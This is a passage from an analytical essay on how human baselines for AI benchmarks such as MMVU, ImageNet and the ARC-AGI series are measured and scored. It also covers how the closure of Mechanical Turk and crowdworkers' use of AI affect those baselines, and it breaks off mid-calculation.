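MMVU applies the same idea to video, with 3,000 questions on clips from 27 specialised subjects. A clip might show a chemical reaction or a medical procedure. In *MMVU*, Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2025) did test people on it, but only five. Three were graduate students, in biology, anaesthesiology and East Asian literature, and the other two had co-written the paper. Each answered the same 120 questions in three rounds.

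| Round | Conditions | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Closed book | 3.5 hours, no outside help | 49.7% |
| Open book | Up to 4 more hours to revise uncertain answers, using the internet and textbooks | 86.8% |
| Oracle | Participants revised their wrong answers with the relevant knowledge supplied | 95.3% |

(One sentence in the paper mentions four participants, but the scores fit only five. For example, the closed-book score in science is 54.7%, which is 82 of the 150 answers that five people would give to 30 questions. No whole number out of 120 gives that percentage.)

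The 37-point gap between the first two rounds is larger than the gap between most models in the paper. GPT-4o scored 66.7%, which is 17 points above people without books and 20 points below people with them. Zhao and colleagues mainly compare GPT-4o with the open-book score and conclude that models fall well short of human experts.

It isn't clear whether a model should be compared with the closed-book or the open-book human score. A model has no textbook open during the test, which favours the closed-book score. But it was trained on a large share of the world's textbooks, and professionals can look things up at work, and both facts favour the open-book score. A paper that reports both scores lets readers choose the one that suits their purpose. MMMU reports only a score with textbooks, and its students might have done much worse without them.

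The second round also gave people more time, so the 37 points don't measure the value of books alone. In the first round they had an average of 105 seconds per question, and the average video lasts 51 seconds, so watching a clip twice left almost no time to think.

Calling these participants "experts" is generous, because everyone answered questions from science, healthcare, the humanities and engineering. The student of East Asian literature, for example, was an expert on only a few of them. An author or one of the best annotators had reviewed each question before release, so the two authors who took part may have already seen some of the 120 questions. If so, their scores would be too high.

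### ImageNet's human error rate came from one person

The well-known human baseline for ImageNet came from even fewer people. In ImageNet's annual contest, models sorted photographs into 1,000 categories, including more than a hundred breeds of dog. A model could name five categories per photograph, and its answer counted as an error only if none was correct.

Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2015), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, reported how two people did on this task. The first practised on 500 images, labelled 1,500 test images and had an error rate of 5.1%. The second practised on 100 images, labelled 258 and had an error rate of 12.0%. The best model of 2014 had an error rate of 6.8% on the first person's images, which is between the two people's rates.

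Later work mostly cited the 5.1% as the human error rate. In February 2015, a team at Microsoft reported a model with a 4.94% error rate in a paper whose title included the phrase "Surpassing Human-Level Performance". A team at Google reported 4.8% a few days later.

Microsoft's lead was 0.16 percentage points. The choice of 1,500 images alone gives the human figure a standard error of 0.57 points, so the lead was well within sampling error even for this one person. The uncertainty about other people was far greater, since the only other person tested made more than twice as many errors. Some of that difference probably came from practice, because a person has to learn the 1,000 categories before using them. The Microsoft team cautioned that its result didn't mean machines were better than people at recognising objects in general.

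Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020) repeated the comparison in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, with five labellers who had trained at length. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects but have a gold label for only one, so the researchers also changed the scoring to accept every category that correctly described the image. Under these rules, only the newest models of 2020 matched the best of the five people. On everyday objects, excluding animals, people were still about 4 points more accurate than the best model.

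By this measure, models reached human level about five years after the first announcements. The new standard was stricter in one respect, because it compared models with the best of five trained people rather than a typical person. But the study reported scores for all five labellers, so readers could see how much they differed.

### Confidence intervals that cover people

Small samples are still common for human baselines. SimpleBench, a text-only test of everyday reasoning and trick questions, has a human score of 83.7% from nine people. Humanity's Sixth Sense, an October 2026 benchmark from the data company Scale AI, has a human score of 93.1% from 20 people.

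Doubling the standard error gives a reasonable 95% interval for large samples but not for small ones, because a handful of people also gives a poor estimate of how much people differ. Statisticians correct for this with a larger multiplier from the t distribution, which is 2.1 for 20 people, 2.8 for five and 4.3 for three. The table shows the results for a sample standard deviation of 10 points.

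| People | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (one MMMU subject) | 5.8 points | ± 25 points |
| 5 (MMVU) | 4.5 points | ± 12 points |
| 9 (SimpleBench) | 3.3 points | ± 8 points |
| 20 (Humanity's Sixth Sense) | 2.2 points | ± 5 points |
| 100 | 1.0 point | ± 2 points |

The benchmarks in brackets only illustrate the sample sizes. An average as high as 93.1% leaves people's scores little room to vary, so the true interval for that benchmark is probably narrower.

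On these assumptions, the average person's score on SimpleBench could be anywhere from 76% to 91%. The SimpleBench team used to state on its website that people outperformed every model, including Claude Fable at 81.9%, but has since crossed this out, along with the words "Still Surpasses" in the subtitle. With nine people tested, a model scoring just above or below 83.7% does not differ clearly from the average person.

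With three students per subject, MMMU's human score is more precise overall than in any single subject, because errors in the 30 subjects largely cancel out. With the second mix of questions from the earlier table, the average score in a single subject has a standard error of about 6 points, while the overall average of 82.5% has a standard error of about 1 point. Comparing a model with these students on the whole benchmark is therefore reasonable, but a claim that it beats them in a single subject, such as pharmacy or music, needs a much larger gap.

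Bootstrapping can also produce an interval that accounts for variation in both people and questions. A team randomly samples people and questions with replacement, calculates the score, and repeats this a few thousand times. The interval is still too narrow when there are very few people. With three, this method underestimates the variance between people by a third.

Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, use a different version that redraws the items and then, for each item, redraws the answers it received. This captures disagreement about an item but ignores who gave each answer. They note that ignoring this is valid if, for example, each person rates at most one item. On MMVU, where five people answered everything, the method would treat 600 answers as if they came from 600 people.

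### More answers per question or more questions

A team that can pay for a fixed number of human answers has to choose between covering more items and collecting more answers per item. Homan and colleagues tested whether collecting a few ratings on each of many items is the best use of the budget for comparing two models.

They simulated the ratings because no public dataset has enough ratings per item for such a test. They fitted statistical distributions to real data, such as five people's ratings of how offensive a tweet is. They then used these distributions to generate ratings by an ideal model, which answers just as people do, and by a slightly distorted copy of it. Finally, they checked how easily a statistical test could detect that the ideal model was better, for different numbers of items and ratings per item.

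The answer depended on how they scored the models. When the score was the average distance between a model's rating of an item and the average human rating, fewer items with more ratings worked better, in some cases up to 100 ratings per item. Even with 1,000 items, a test needed at least 25 ratings for each to detect the difference. When the score was the share of items on which one model came closer than the other to the average human rating, more items with fewer ratings worked better, because a small error in the human average changes every distance but seldom changes which model is closer.

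The simulations are good evidence that three to five ratings are too few for subjective questions, where the gold label is an average of opinions. The exact numbers are less certain because they depend on the distributions that Homan and colleagues chose by eye and on how they distorted the second model.

Their result doesn't apply to a human baseline on questions with a known answer, such as those in MMMU. Such a baseline is usually meant to estimate the average person's accuracy, and extra answers to the same question add little. The next table compares four ways to allocate 900 answers. It assumes that people's abilities have a standard deviation of 10 points and that the questions vary in difficulty as in the second mix above.

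| People | Questions per person | Different questions in total | Answers per question | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 60 | 60 | 15 | 3.9 points |
| 15 | 60 | 900 | 1 | 2.9 points |
| 30 | 30 | 900 | 1 | 2.2 points |
| 90 | 10 | 900 | 1 | 1.6 points |

Giving the 15 people different questions reduces the error by a quarter without requiring more answers. Recruiting more people and asking each one fewer questions reduces it further. This also avoids the problem on SuperGLUE, where people answered as little as 3% of a task's questions.

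But if only one person answers a question and their answer differs from the gold label, nobody can tell which is wrong. A majority vote also needs several answers to each question. A sensible compromise is to collect one answer to most questions and five or more to a random subset, and use that subset to look for faulty gold labels.

### A scale based on the world's population

Even a precise score describes only the people who took the test. In *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) propose comparing AI with the world's population as a single reference instead.

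Testing a random sample of the world's population would be extremely expensive, so the researchers estimate how it would do. They start with questions from existing tests whose share of correct answers is public, including PISA and TIMSS, two international school assessments, and ICAR, a free collection of reasoning tests. For each question, they give a language model the text, the correct answer, a description of the test takers and the share who got it right. The model then estimates what share of the world's population would get it right, taking into account age, schooling, forgetting, health and language.

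A formula turns this share, p, into a level of difficulty:

L = −log_B(p)

With a base B of 10, a question is at level 1 if one person in ten can answer it, and at level 2 if one in a hundred can. A language model also rates how much each question requires each of 18 abilities and kinds of knowledge, such as attention, reasoning or social understanding. An AI system could then receive a level for each ability that would indicate how rare its performance is among people.

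The advantages of this idea are that researchers must state whom they mean by "human" and that a level of 2 would mean the same on every benchmark, whereas 82.6% on MMMU and 83.7% on SimpleBench are not comparable. Its weakness is the estimate of p.

Romero and colleagues checked the method by having language models estimate the results of everyone in a dataset from those of one subgroup, such as younger participants. On ICAR, the estimates were off by 3 to 4 percentage points on average, compared with about 7 for the subgroup's own results. On TIMSS, which covers many countries, the estimates were off by 12 to 16 points. They also correlated less with the true results (about 0.5 to 0.7) than the subgroup's unadjusted results did (about 0.83), so the language models' adjustment made the ranking of the questions worse.

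The TIMSS result is more relevant, because going from a sample to the whole world means crossing countries, languages and school systems. Both checks were also easier than the real task, because each subgroup was part of the larger group the language model had to estimate, and everyone in that group had taken the test. The world's population includes hundreds of millions of adults who can't read, and none of these datasets shows how they would do. Romero and colleagues acknowledge that language models have a Western bias and that the errors grow with cultural distance. They expect better models to reduce the problem, which is possible, but only new data from people outside the usual samples could confirm it.

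The scale also needs work. For a level to mean the same thing for every ability, one base should fit them all, but the estimated bases range from about 32 for the volume of material in a question to about 1 for comprehension. A base of 1 means that questions rated higher for comprehension were no harder for people, so the comprehension levels don't measure difficulty. Questions rated higher for social understanding came out as easier, probably because there were few of them.

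Multiple-choice questions may be part of the reason. Someone who guesses among four options is right 25% of the time, so p can hardly fall below 0.25, and with a base of 10 the level can't rise much above 0.6. Unless the estimates are corrected for guessing, a multiple-choice question that only one person in a thousand understands will look almost as easy as one that a third of the world can answer.

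The proposal cannot yet be used for multimodal benchmarks because Romero and colleagues excluded every question that needs an image. For now, it is more reliable to test a few hundred adults from a known population, as the Google DeepMind proposal in the first section recommends. The sample would not represent the whole world, but the score would come from people who had taken the test.

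## How the ARC-AGI series changed its human baseline

Even a study of several hundred adults can produce very different human scores, depending on how they are calculated. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI puzzle benchmarks, paid more than 400 members of the public to try each of the last two versions. It reports that humans can solve 100% of the tasks in both, yet individual participants failed about half the time. The scores differ because a task counts toward the 100% if somebody can solve it, even if many other participants fail.

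### Pictures for people, numbers for models

The AI researcher François Chollet introduced the first version, now called ARC-AGI-1, in 2019. Each task shows a few pairs of grids made of coloured squares. In every pair, the same unstated rule turns the first grid into the second, for example by making all the objects fall to the bottom. The test taker must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid to produce the whole answer, and has two attempts.

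People see the grids as pictures, but models usually receive them as rows of numbers, one number per colour. *H-ARC* (LeGris, Vong and colleagues, 2024) compared people with two AI systems. One received only lists of numbers. The other received both numbers and images, and wrote thousands of short programs to find one that produced the right answer.

A person sees at a glance that some squares form a cross, but a model that reads the grid as numbers, row by row, has to reconstruct the shape. In a grid 30 squares wide, a square and the one directly below it are 30 numbers apart. People have the handicap of drawing the answer with a mouse, and answers in the public evaluation set average 235 squares. LeGris and colleagues found that people did about as well on large grids as on small ones in this set, so slips in drawing seem to matter little.

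ARC-AGI-3, the newest version, consists of small video games. After each move, a person sees a picture, while a model receives a grid of 4,096 numbers. Researchers disagree about how much this number format holds models back. The foundation's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), argues that the format isn't what limits models, citing one game on which Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% by itself and 97.1% with extra software from Duke University. But this software let the model run code on earlier grids, so it may have helped the model read them. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues instead that perceiving the grids limits scores more than planning does. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a model reasons worse than people, who never had to read the numbers.

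### ARC-AGI-1: two testers and 1,729 crowdworkers

The official human score on ARC-AGI-1 came from two people who tried its 100 private tasks, which the organisers keep secret for competitions. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that they scored 97% and 98%, and that together they solved every task. The leaderboard used 98% as its human score.

These two were probably not typical. In *ARC-AGI-2*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) write that people "at the higher end of the intelligence distribution" could solve over 97% of the tasks.

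LeGris and colleagues tested 1,729 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers on the 800 public tasks, which are split evenly between a training set and a harder evaluation set. They paid each person $10 for five random tasks (some early participants had ten), plus $1 if the person had solved a randomly chosen task and adequately described their solution. People took 29 minutes on average on the evaluation set, so the base pay was about $21 an hour.

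LeGris and colleagues gave people three attempts at each evaluation task, and the average success rate was 64.2%. The benchmark's current rules allow two attempts. The average rate was 60.2% after two attempts and 47.8% after one.

The 98% and 60% scores are hard to compare because the two testers and the crowdworkers had different tasks. But the private tasks are generally harder than the public ones, so the gap would probably be larger if both groups had tried the same tasks.

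The crowdworkers' score is also uncertain because many people quit. Of the 946 people who started on the evaluation set, 242 didn't finish, and 13.3% of the expected answers are missing. The average would have been 55.9% if all the missing answers had been wrong, and 68.9% if they had all been right. Neither extreme is likely, but they are 13 points apart. The standard error from the choice of people is only about one point, even if individual scores vary by 35 points. Recruiting more people would not have narrowed the 13-point range unless a smaller share of them had quit.

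About ten workers tried each evaluation task, and 98.8% of the tasks were solved by at least one of them. This figure is not comparable to the best tester's 98%, which is one person's score. Individual results varied widely, with 34% of the workers solving every task they tried and 17% solving none.

For years it made little difference which human score people used, because models scored far below all of them. The better of the two AI systems in LeGris and colleagues' comparison solved 42% of the evaluation tasks. In late 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 76% on a similar set of tasks, and 88% with much more computing power. Chollet and colleagues write that it passed the "nominal human baseline", but although o3 scored higher than the average crowdworker, it scored lower than both of the original testers.

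### ARC-AGI-2: what "100%" meant

ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, uses the same format as ARC-AGI-1 but has harder tasks. Chollet and colleagues tested candidate tasks on 407 people, who worked alone at computers in a conference room. A task could enter the benchmark only if at least two people had solved one or more of its test grids within two attempts.

About a third of the candidate tasks had more than one test grid, and such a task could pass this filter even if nobody had solved all of it. The "100%" therefore means that at least two people solved some part of each task. It doesn't mean that anybody scored 100%, and no participant tried the whole benchmark. According to the paper, two outside testers also completed every evaluation task, but it's unclear whether this was a separate, stricter check.

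The same study supports several other human scores.

| Human score | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 62% | Successful attempts at all test grids, including those from rejected tasks |
| 66% | Successful attempts at test grids, reported after task selection |
| 75% | Success rate averaged over tasks, probably including many easy training tasks |
| About 50% | Success rate on the semi-private set |
| 100% | Share of tasks that at least two people solved at least in part |

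The semi-private set matters most for comparisons with AI, because the leaderboard scores of commercial models come from its 120 unpublished tasks. On average, about 4.8 people solved each task, which is 53% of those who tried it if nine people did and 48% if ten did.

In late 2025, the company Poetiq combined Google's Gemini 3 Pro with software that repeatedly refines the model's answers, and the system scored 54%. This put it level with the average participant, though only about halfway to human level if the human score is taken to be 100%.

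### How the filter flatters people

The filter lets through some tasks that very few people can solve. Suppose that one person in nine can solve a task and that nine people try it. The chance that at least two of them succeed is

1 − (8/9)⁹ − 9 × (1/9) × (8/9)⁸ = 1 − 0.346 − 0.390 ≈ 0.26

So about a quarter of such tasks would pass. They would also look easier than they are, because a task passes only if the people who tried it happened to do unusually well. The next table shows both effects when nine people try each task.

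| Share of people who can solve the task | Chance of passing the filter | Average success rate recorded for tasks that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7% | 24% |
| 11% | 26% | 26% |
| 20% | 56% | 30% |
| 30% | 80% | 35% |
| 50% | 98% | 51% |

A task that 11% of people can solve would enter the benchmark with an average recorded success rate of 26%. This bias is large for the hardest tasks and almost disappears for tasks that half of people can solve. It probably raises the overall human score by only a few points, since the average semi-private task had nearly five solvers. Testing a new group of people who had no part in choosing the tasks would give a score without this bias.

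### Why $5 per solved task rewards skipping

Participants in the ARC-AGI-2 study received $115 to $150 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each task they solved. The bonus was meant to make people try hard, but because their time was limited, it also gave them a reason to abandon difficult tasks.

People spent a median of 2.3 minutes on a test grid and solved 62% of them. If we treat each grid as a task, moving on to a new one earned about

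$5 × 0.62 / 2.3 = $1.35 a minute

Suppose a participant is stuck, and five more minutes would give a 50% chance of success. Staying would earn $2.50 on average, or 50 cents a minute, so a participant who wants to earn the most should leave. If participants had a fixed set of tasks and no time limit, they would earn nothing by giving up.

Chollet and colleagues treated any view of a task longer than five seconds as an attempt, so skipping a task after ten seconds counted as a failure. The human success rate on hard tasks may therefore be lower than people could achieve with more patience. Skipping may have been uncommon, though, since most participants followed the instruction to work through the tasks in order and only occasionally went back to one they hadn't solved.

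### Testing people on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026 with 135 games, of which 25 are public. Each game has several levels. The player gets no instructions, so they have to find out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it.

During a preview in 2025, many people played three of the games online. ARC Prize did not use their results as a baseline, because some players might have practised anonymously before logging in. It tested people in San Francisco instead. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports 458 participants, and the technical report gives 486 without explaining the difference. Participants earned $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session and $5 for each game they completed. They had one attempt per game, though they could restart the level they were on. Staff asked them to wrap up after 20 minutes and stopped them after 30.

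Some participants rushed through the games, abandoning hard ones to try more of the easy ones. The organisers excluded these sessions and said the participants had misunderstood the incentives. But they may have understood them, because completing easy games was the quickest way to earn the bonus.

Other participants also gave up early. The median unsuccessful attempt lasted 5.9 minutes, although people were allowed 20. Some would probably have completed more games if they had kept going.

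The rules for counting attempts have the opposite effect from those of ARC-AGI-2. A play counts as an attempt only if the player took more than 30 actions, so people who quit a game almost at once don't count as failures. The technical report mentions about nine games per session but records only 2,893 attempts by 486 people, or about six each. The excluded sessions and very short plays may account for the difference. If so, the published success rates somewhat overstate how often people succeeded at the games they opened.

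As with ARC-AGI-2, a game qualified if at least two people completed it, usually out of about ten, so one could qualify even if most players didn't finish it. Players completed every level in only 145 (42%) of the 342 plays that ARC Prize lists for the public games. All ten players completed one game, but only two of 14 completed another. The private games are harder for both people and AI.

### How ARC-AGI-3 scores a model

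On the first two versions, a model's score is the share of tasks it solves. On ARC-AGI-3, it also depends on how many actions the model needs:

level score = (actions in the human baseline / actions by the model)²

A model that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% for the level, one that takes ten times as many gets 1%, and one that doesn't complete the level gets zero. Only actions that affect the game count, so thinking doesn't lower the score. Later levels count more than earlier ones, with level 5 weighted five times as heavily as level 1.

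When ARC-AGI-3 launched, the human baseline for each level was the second-lowest number of actions among the first-time players, usually about ten people. A model's score on each level was capped at 100%. The foundation announced that humans could solve all the games, while every leading model scored below 1%. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* (2026) cautioned that these two figures are on different scales. The human figure counts games that at least two people completed, whereas a model's score measures its efficiency relative to one of the best players.

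Critics objected that the second-best of ten people isn't an ordinary person. François Chollet replied on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, that the testers were regular people, many of them unemployed or underemployed, whereas other benchmarks often use people with doctorates. He added that the formula discourages trying actions at random and resembles a standard measure from robot navigation. (That measure doesn't square the ratio.)

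Chollet's reply addresses the complaint about how the ten people were recruited, but not the complaint about selecting the second-best of them. Even if the ten are ordinary, the second-best is on average at about the 82nd percentile of the group they came from. The same problem arose with MMMU's use of its "best" students.

### From the second-best player to the median

In April 2026, ARC Prize changed the baseline to the median player and raised the maximum score for a level to 115%. It said it changed the baseline because of luck. In at least one level, players had to make an early choice blindly, and the wrong choice could rule out the shortest solution, so one lucky player could set a standard that skill alone couldn't reach. The higher maximum lets very good play on some levels make up for weaker play on another.

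In an invented example, ten people try a level and five complete it, using 20, 25, 40, 60 and 90 actions. The original baseline is 25 actions and the new one is 40. A model completes the level in 50 actions.

| Player | Actions | Score with the second-best baseline | Score with the median baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best person | 20 | 100% | 115% |
| Second | 25 | 100% | 115% |
| Third | 40 | 39% | 100% |
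| Fourth | 60 | 17% | 44% |
| Fifth | 90 | 8% | 20% |
| Five who didn't complete it | – | 0% | 0% |
| Average of all ten people | – | 26% | 39% |
| Model | 50 | 25% | 64% |

The model did better than seven of the ten people, but it scores 25% under the original rule and 64% under the new one. The average person scores 39% even under the new rule, although 100% is supposed to represent human performance.

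The average is so low partly because the median covers only people who completed the level. In the example, the "median" player came third out of ten, which on average corresponds to about the 73rd percentile of everyone who might have tried. *VISTA* (2026), which tests models on these games in visual form, uses this baseline as its reference for a "novice player", though many novices never complete the later levels.

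The change made no difference on the hardest levels. When an even number of people finish a level, ARC Prize uses the slower of the two in the middle. If two or three people finish, the baseline is therefore still the second-best player, but if all ten finish, it moves from second place to sixth. This makes the new rule most lenient on easy levels, which tend to come early in a game and carry the least weight.

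Some objections apply to the new rule too. momom2, a user of the forum LessWrong, complains that the organisers count only successful players and never examine whether the average person scores 100%. The example shows that this criticism is fair. momom2 exaggerates, however, in arguing that the squared ratio makes the score nearly all-or-nothing, since a model that needs 20% more actions than the baseline still gets 69%.

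The choice of baseline doesn't explain why models did so badly at launch. The best score was 0.37% under the original rule and 0.50% after the change. ARC Prize stops a model once it has used five times the baseline number of actions, so any level it completes earns at least 4% under the current rule. A model with a total of 0.50% can therefore have completed levels that make up at most an eighth of the total weight.

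### Which people the latest models surpass

Scores then rose quickly. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% in July 2026. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on an adapted one, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% and 100% on the two setups, according to Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led on the standard setup with 81.2%.

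The standard setup lets a model keep notes between moves but discards the rest of its reasoning. The adapted setup also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long histories to fit. The choice of setup can affect the score more than how long the model thinks. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% on the adapted setup with its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points higher than at maximum effort on the standard setup.

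ARC Prize sensibly uses the standard setup to compare companies' models under identical conditions. For a comparison with people, the adapted setup seems fairer, because people remember why they made their earlier moves. Neither setup exactly matches the participants' conditions, since they had no scratch pad.

The table sets GPT-6.2 Astra's scores, most of them from ARC Prize's *Results*, beside two kinds of human figure.

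| Version | Official human figure | What individuals achieved | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 98%, the better of two testers | 60% after two attempts (crowdworkers, public evaluation set) | 98.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 100%, tasks that two people solved at least in part | About 50% (semi-private set) | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 100%, games that two people completed | 42% of plays completed the game (public games) | 70.3% standard, 100% adapted |

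On ARC-AGI-2, the model scores far above the average participant but below the official "100%". On ARC-AGI-1, its half-point lead over the best tester is too small to be meaningful, especially since the two were given different tasks.

A score of 70.3% on ARC-AGI-3 is harder to interpret. It could mean the model completed every level with about 19% more actions than the baseline, or that it matched the baseline in 70% of the games and completed no levels in the rest. It doesn't mean the model beat 70% of people.

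Even so, 70.3% is probably higher than the average participant would score. For five of the public games, ARC Prize lists how many levels each of the ten players completed. A player's score for a game can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed, and across these five games that limit averages 67%. Most players would score below their limit because they would also lose marks for extra actions. These five games were also easier for people than the average public game, while the model's 70.3% comes from the harder semi-private set.

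GPT-6.2 Astra's score of 100% on the adapted setup means it did at least as well overall as the median successful player, and so much better than the typical participant. It may still have been less efficient than the baseline on some levels, because a level can score up to 115% and offset a lower score on another. In a five-level game, a model that scored 115% on the first four levels could use 19% more actions than the baseline on the last and still get 100%.

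A perfect score also doesn't show whether the model beats the best people, because the score is capped and doesn't measure how far the model exceeds the baseline. ARC Prize gave more detail for GPT-6 Astra, which used fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels and 52% fewer on average. To find out whether any participant did better, ARC Prize would have to compare the model's action count on each level with the lowest count by any participant, using data it already has.

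The people in these comparisons all had 90 minutes to spend at a testing centre in San Francisco, and they were seeing each game for the first time. ARC Prize could make its scores much easier to interpret by scoring every participant with the formula it uses for models, counting uncompleted levels as zero, and publishing the average. Other researchers can already do this for the public games, because ARC Prize has released the step-by-step recordings.

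## The closure of Mechanical Turk and workers' use of AI

Nobody can repeat many of the older human baselines with the same kind of participants, although anyone can rescore ARC Prize's recordings. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk provided VQA's human score, tried ARC-AGI-1 and took part in several of the experiments on pay. Amazon closed the service to new customers on 30 July 2026 and, according to its *Closure FAQs* (2026), shut it permanently on 30 September.

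Amazon wrote only that it decided to close Mechanical Turk "following an assessment". The Financial Times columnist Sarah O'Connor, in *AI and the new Mechanical Turk* (2026), had already linked the platform's decline to language models that can do the same small jobs, but Amazon hasn't given that as a reason.

Transaction histories remain available until 28 January 2027, so a team that never published what it paid its workers should save its records before then.

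### What a new pool can and cannot replace

A benchmark team can still give the old questions to people on Prolific or another platform, and the result is a valid baseline for those people. If the original team published the individual answers, as VQA's did, researchers can also compare the old and new workers, for example with cross-kappa on the yes/no questions. A high value would be good evidence that the labels don't depend on one platform.

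Low agreement between annotators, or a human score that differs from an earlier one, would be hard to explain. If Mechanical Turk workers scored 80% on a test in 2015 and a Prolific sample scores 75% today, the new participants may differ from the old ones, the pay may have changed, some questions may be out of date, or some participants may have used AI. While both platforms were open, a team could measure the difference between them separately by running the test on both in the same week.

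The closure of Mechanical Turk probably harmed research less than it might seem, because the workers of 2015 had in effect already gone. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) surveyed 49 Mechanical Turk workers in the summer of 2025 and suspected 83.7% of them of using AI to write their answers. Researchers who reran an old baseline on the platform that year would have learned little about the people who took the original test.

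### How many crowdworkers use AI

The best-known estimate of workers' AI use is from June 2023, half a year after the release of ChatGPT. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, paid Mechanical Turk workers $1 to summarise the abstract of a medical paper in about 100 words. They collected 46 different summaries from 44 people and estimated that 33% to 46% of the summaries came from AI.

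The researchers trained a detector on summaries that people had written for a study before ChatGPT existed, and on 320 that ChatGPT wrote from the same instructions. The detector was right on at least 97% of held-out texts. It gives each text a probability of being AI-written. Counting summaries above 50% as AI-written gives 21 of the 46, and counting only those above 98% gives 15. The range of 33% to 46% therefore reflects the choice of cut-off and leaves out sampling error. The confidence intervals of the two estimates together run from 20% to 61%.

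According to keystroke records, workers typed five of the summaries without any pasting, and the detector classified all five as human. This supports the detector's accuracy, but five is a small sample. The team had also chosen a task that is laborious for people and easy for AI, so the estimate is weak evidence of how often workers use AI for tasks that take one click.

A month later, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues gave the task to 168 people on Prolific and again estimated that about a third used AI (*Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, 2023).

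By 2025 Mechanical Turk and Prolific looked very different. In a five-minute survey on privacy and drones, Xu and Malkin suspected only 8% of 50 Prolific participants of using AI. They flagged people who copied the questions and pasted in outside text, pasted something into every open question, or admitted using AI, but they couldn't confirm any individual case. About 41% of the Mechanical Turk participants had closely related IP addresses, so one person or group may have controlled several of those accounts.

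Researchers who collect such data have noticed the problem. For *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues surveyed 155 researchers, of whom 100 had crowdsourced written answers. Of those 100, 44 had seen AI use in their data. This is a share of researchers, not of workers. A single pasted answer is enough for a researcher to say yes, while use that nobody noticed doesn't count. People who worry about the issue were also more likely to respond. (Nine of the 155 admitted to using AI to fill in the survey.)

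Of the 44 researchers, 28 treated unusually fast work as a sign of AI use. Speed may be a poor guide, because the suspected AI users in Xu and Malkin's study took longer than the others (a median of 10 minutes versus 6), though the difference wasn't statistically significant.

### Fully automated participants

In the cases above, a person consults a chatbot, but an AI agent can also open a survey in a browser and complete it alone. Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, looked for agents among 5,200 respondents from ten platforms. They detected automation in 11% to 16% of responses on Mechanical Turk and at most 1% on every other platform. The automated responses on Mechanical Turk looked more like the work of conventional scripts than of language models. Differences in the quality of human answers between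 platforms were several times larger than any effect of AI.

Prolific funded this study, employs two of its authors and built the detector. In Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, Gordon reports that the detector correctly classified all 125 surveys completed by AI and all 124 completed by people. The political scientist Sean Westwood, who showed in 2025 that AI agents could infiltrate surveys, objects that outsiders can't verify the results because Prolific hasn't released the detector.

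*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Chen, Urminsky and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher figures. On seven platforms, between 6% and 41% of participants failed tests designed to detect AI, compared with 2.4% of people tested in person. If people answering online without AI failed as rarely as those tested in person, a 6% failure rate would mean that about 4% of participants were AI. But people at home are probably less attentive, so carelessness may explain some failures. The two studies' figures may also differ because Gordon and colleagues' main check examines the software environment, which would not reveal a person who reads answers off a chatbot.

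Low rates of automation may not last. Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026) found in *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate* that freely downloadable agents could complete a survey for little more than the price of the electricity.

### Little evidence on image tasks

Nearly all of this research concerns written answers and opinion surveys. None of these studies measured how often workers use AI to label images or answer questions about them, so applying the figure of a third to a multimodal benchmark would be a guess.

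Workers' temptation to use AI probably depends on the task. Labelling a face "happy" takes about two seconds, and asking a chatbot would only slow the worker down, but it could save ten minutes on a circuit diagram from an engineering exam. Gordon and colleagues found that people used AI particularly on open-ended or difficult questions. If participants work unsupervised, human baselines on hard tests like MMMU are therefore likely to be more exposed to AI use than simple image labels are.

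Images are no longer much of an obstacle for AI. Xu and Malkin point out that a worker can give a chatbot a screenshot. In Rilla and colleagues' tests, commercial agents that could see the page generally solved a question about a visual illusion. Video may still be harder. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) cites a study in which 98% of Prolific respondents and 17% of AI agents passed a video attention check. However, models are improving too fast to rely on such a gap for long.

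Detection is also more difficult on multiple-choice questions, because a click on option B has no writing style.

### What pasted answers do to the numbers

Suppose that people answer questions about images with two equally common answers. Workers who do the task themselves are right 80% of the time and make their errors independently. The other 40% of workers paste answers from one model, which gives all of them the same answer to the same question. If the model is right 90% of the time, the human baseline becomes

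0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 90% = 84%

If 40% of workers paste the model's answers, the model's real lead of 10 points shrinks to a measured 6. In general, if a share s of workers do this, the measured gap is 1 − s times the real one, whether the model or humans are ahead.

To find the agreement between two randomly chosen workers, we need three cases:

- Both do the task themselves (36% of pairs). They agree 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time.
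- One pastes (48% of pairs). They agree 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of the time.
- Both paste (16% of pairs). They always agree.

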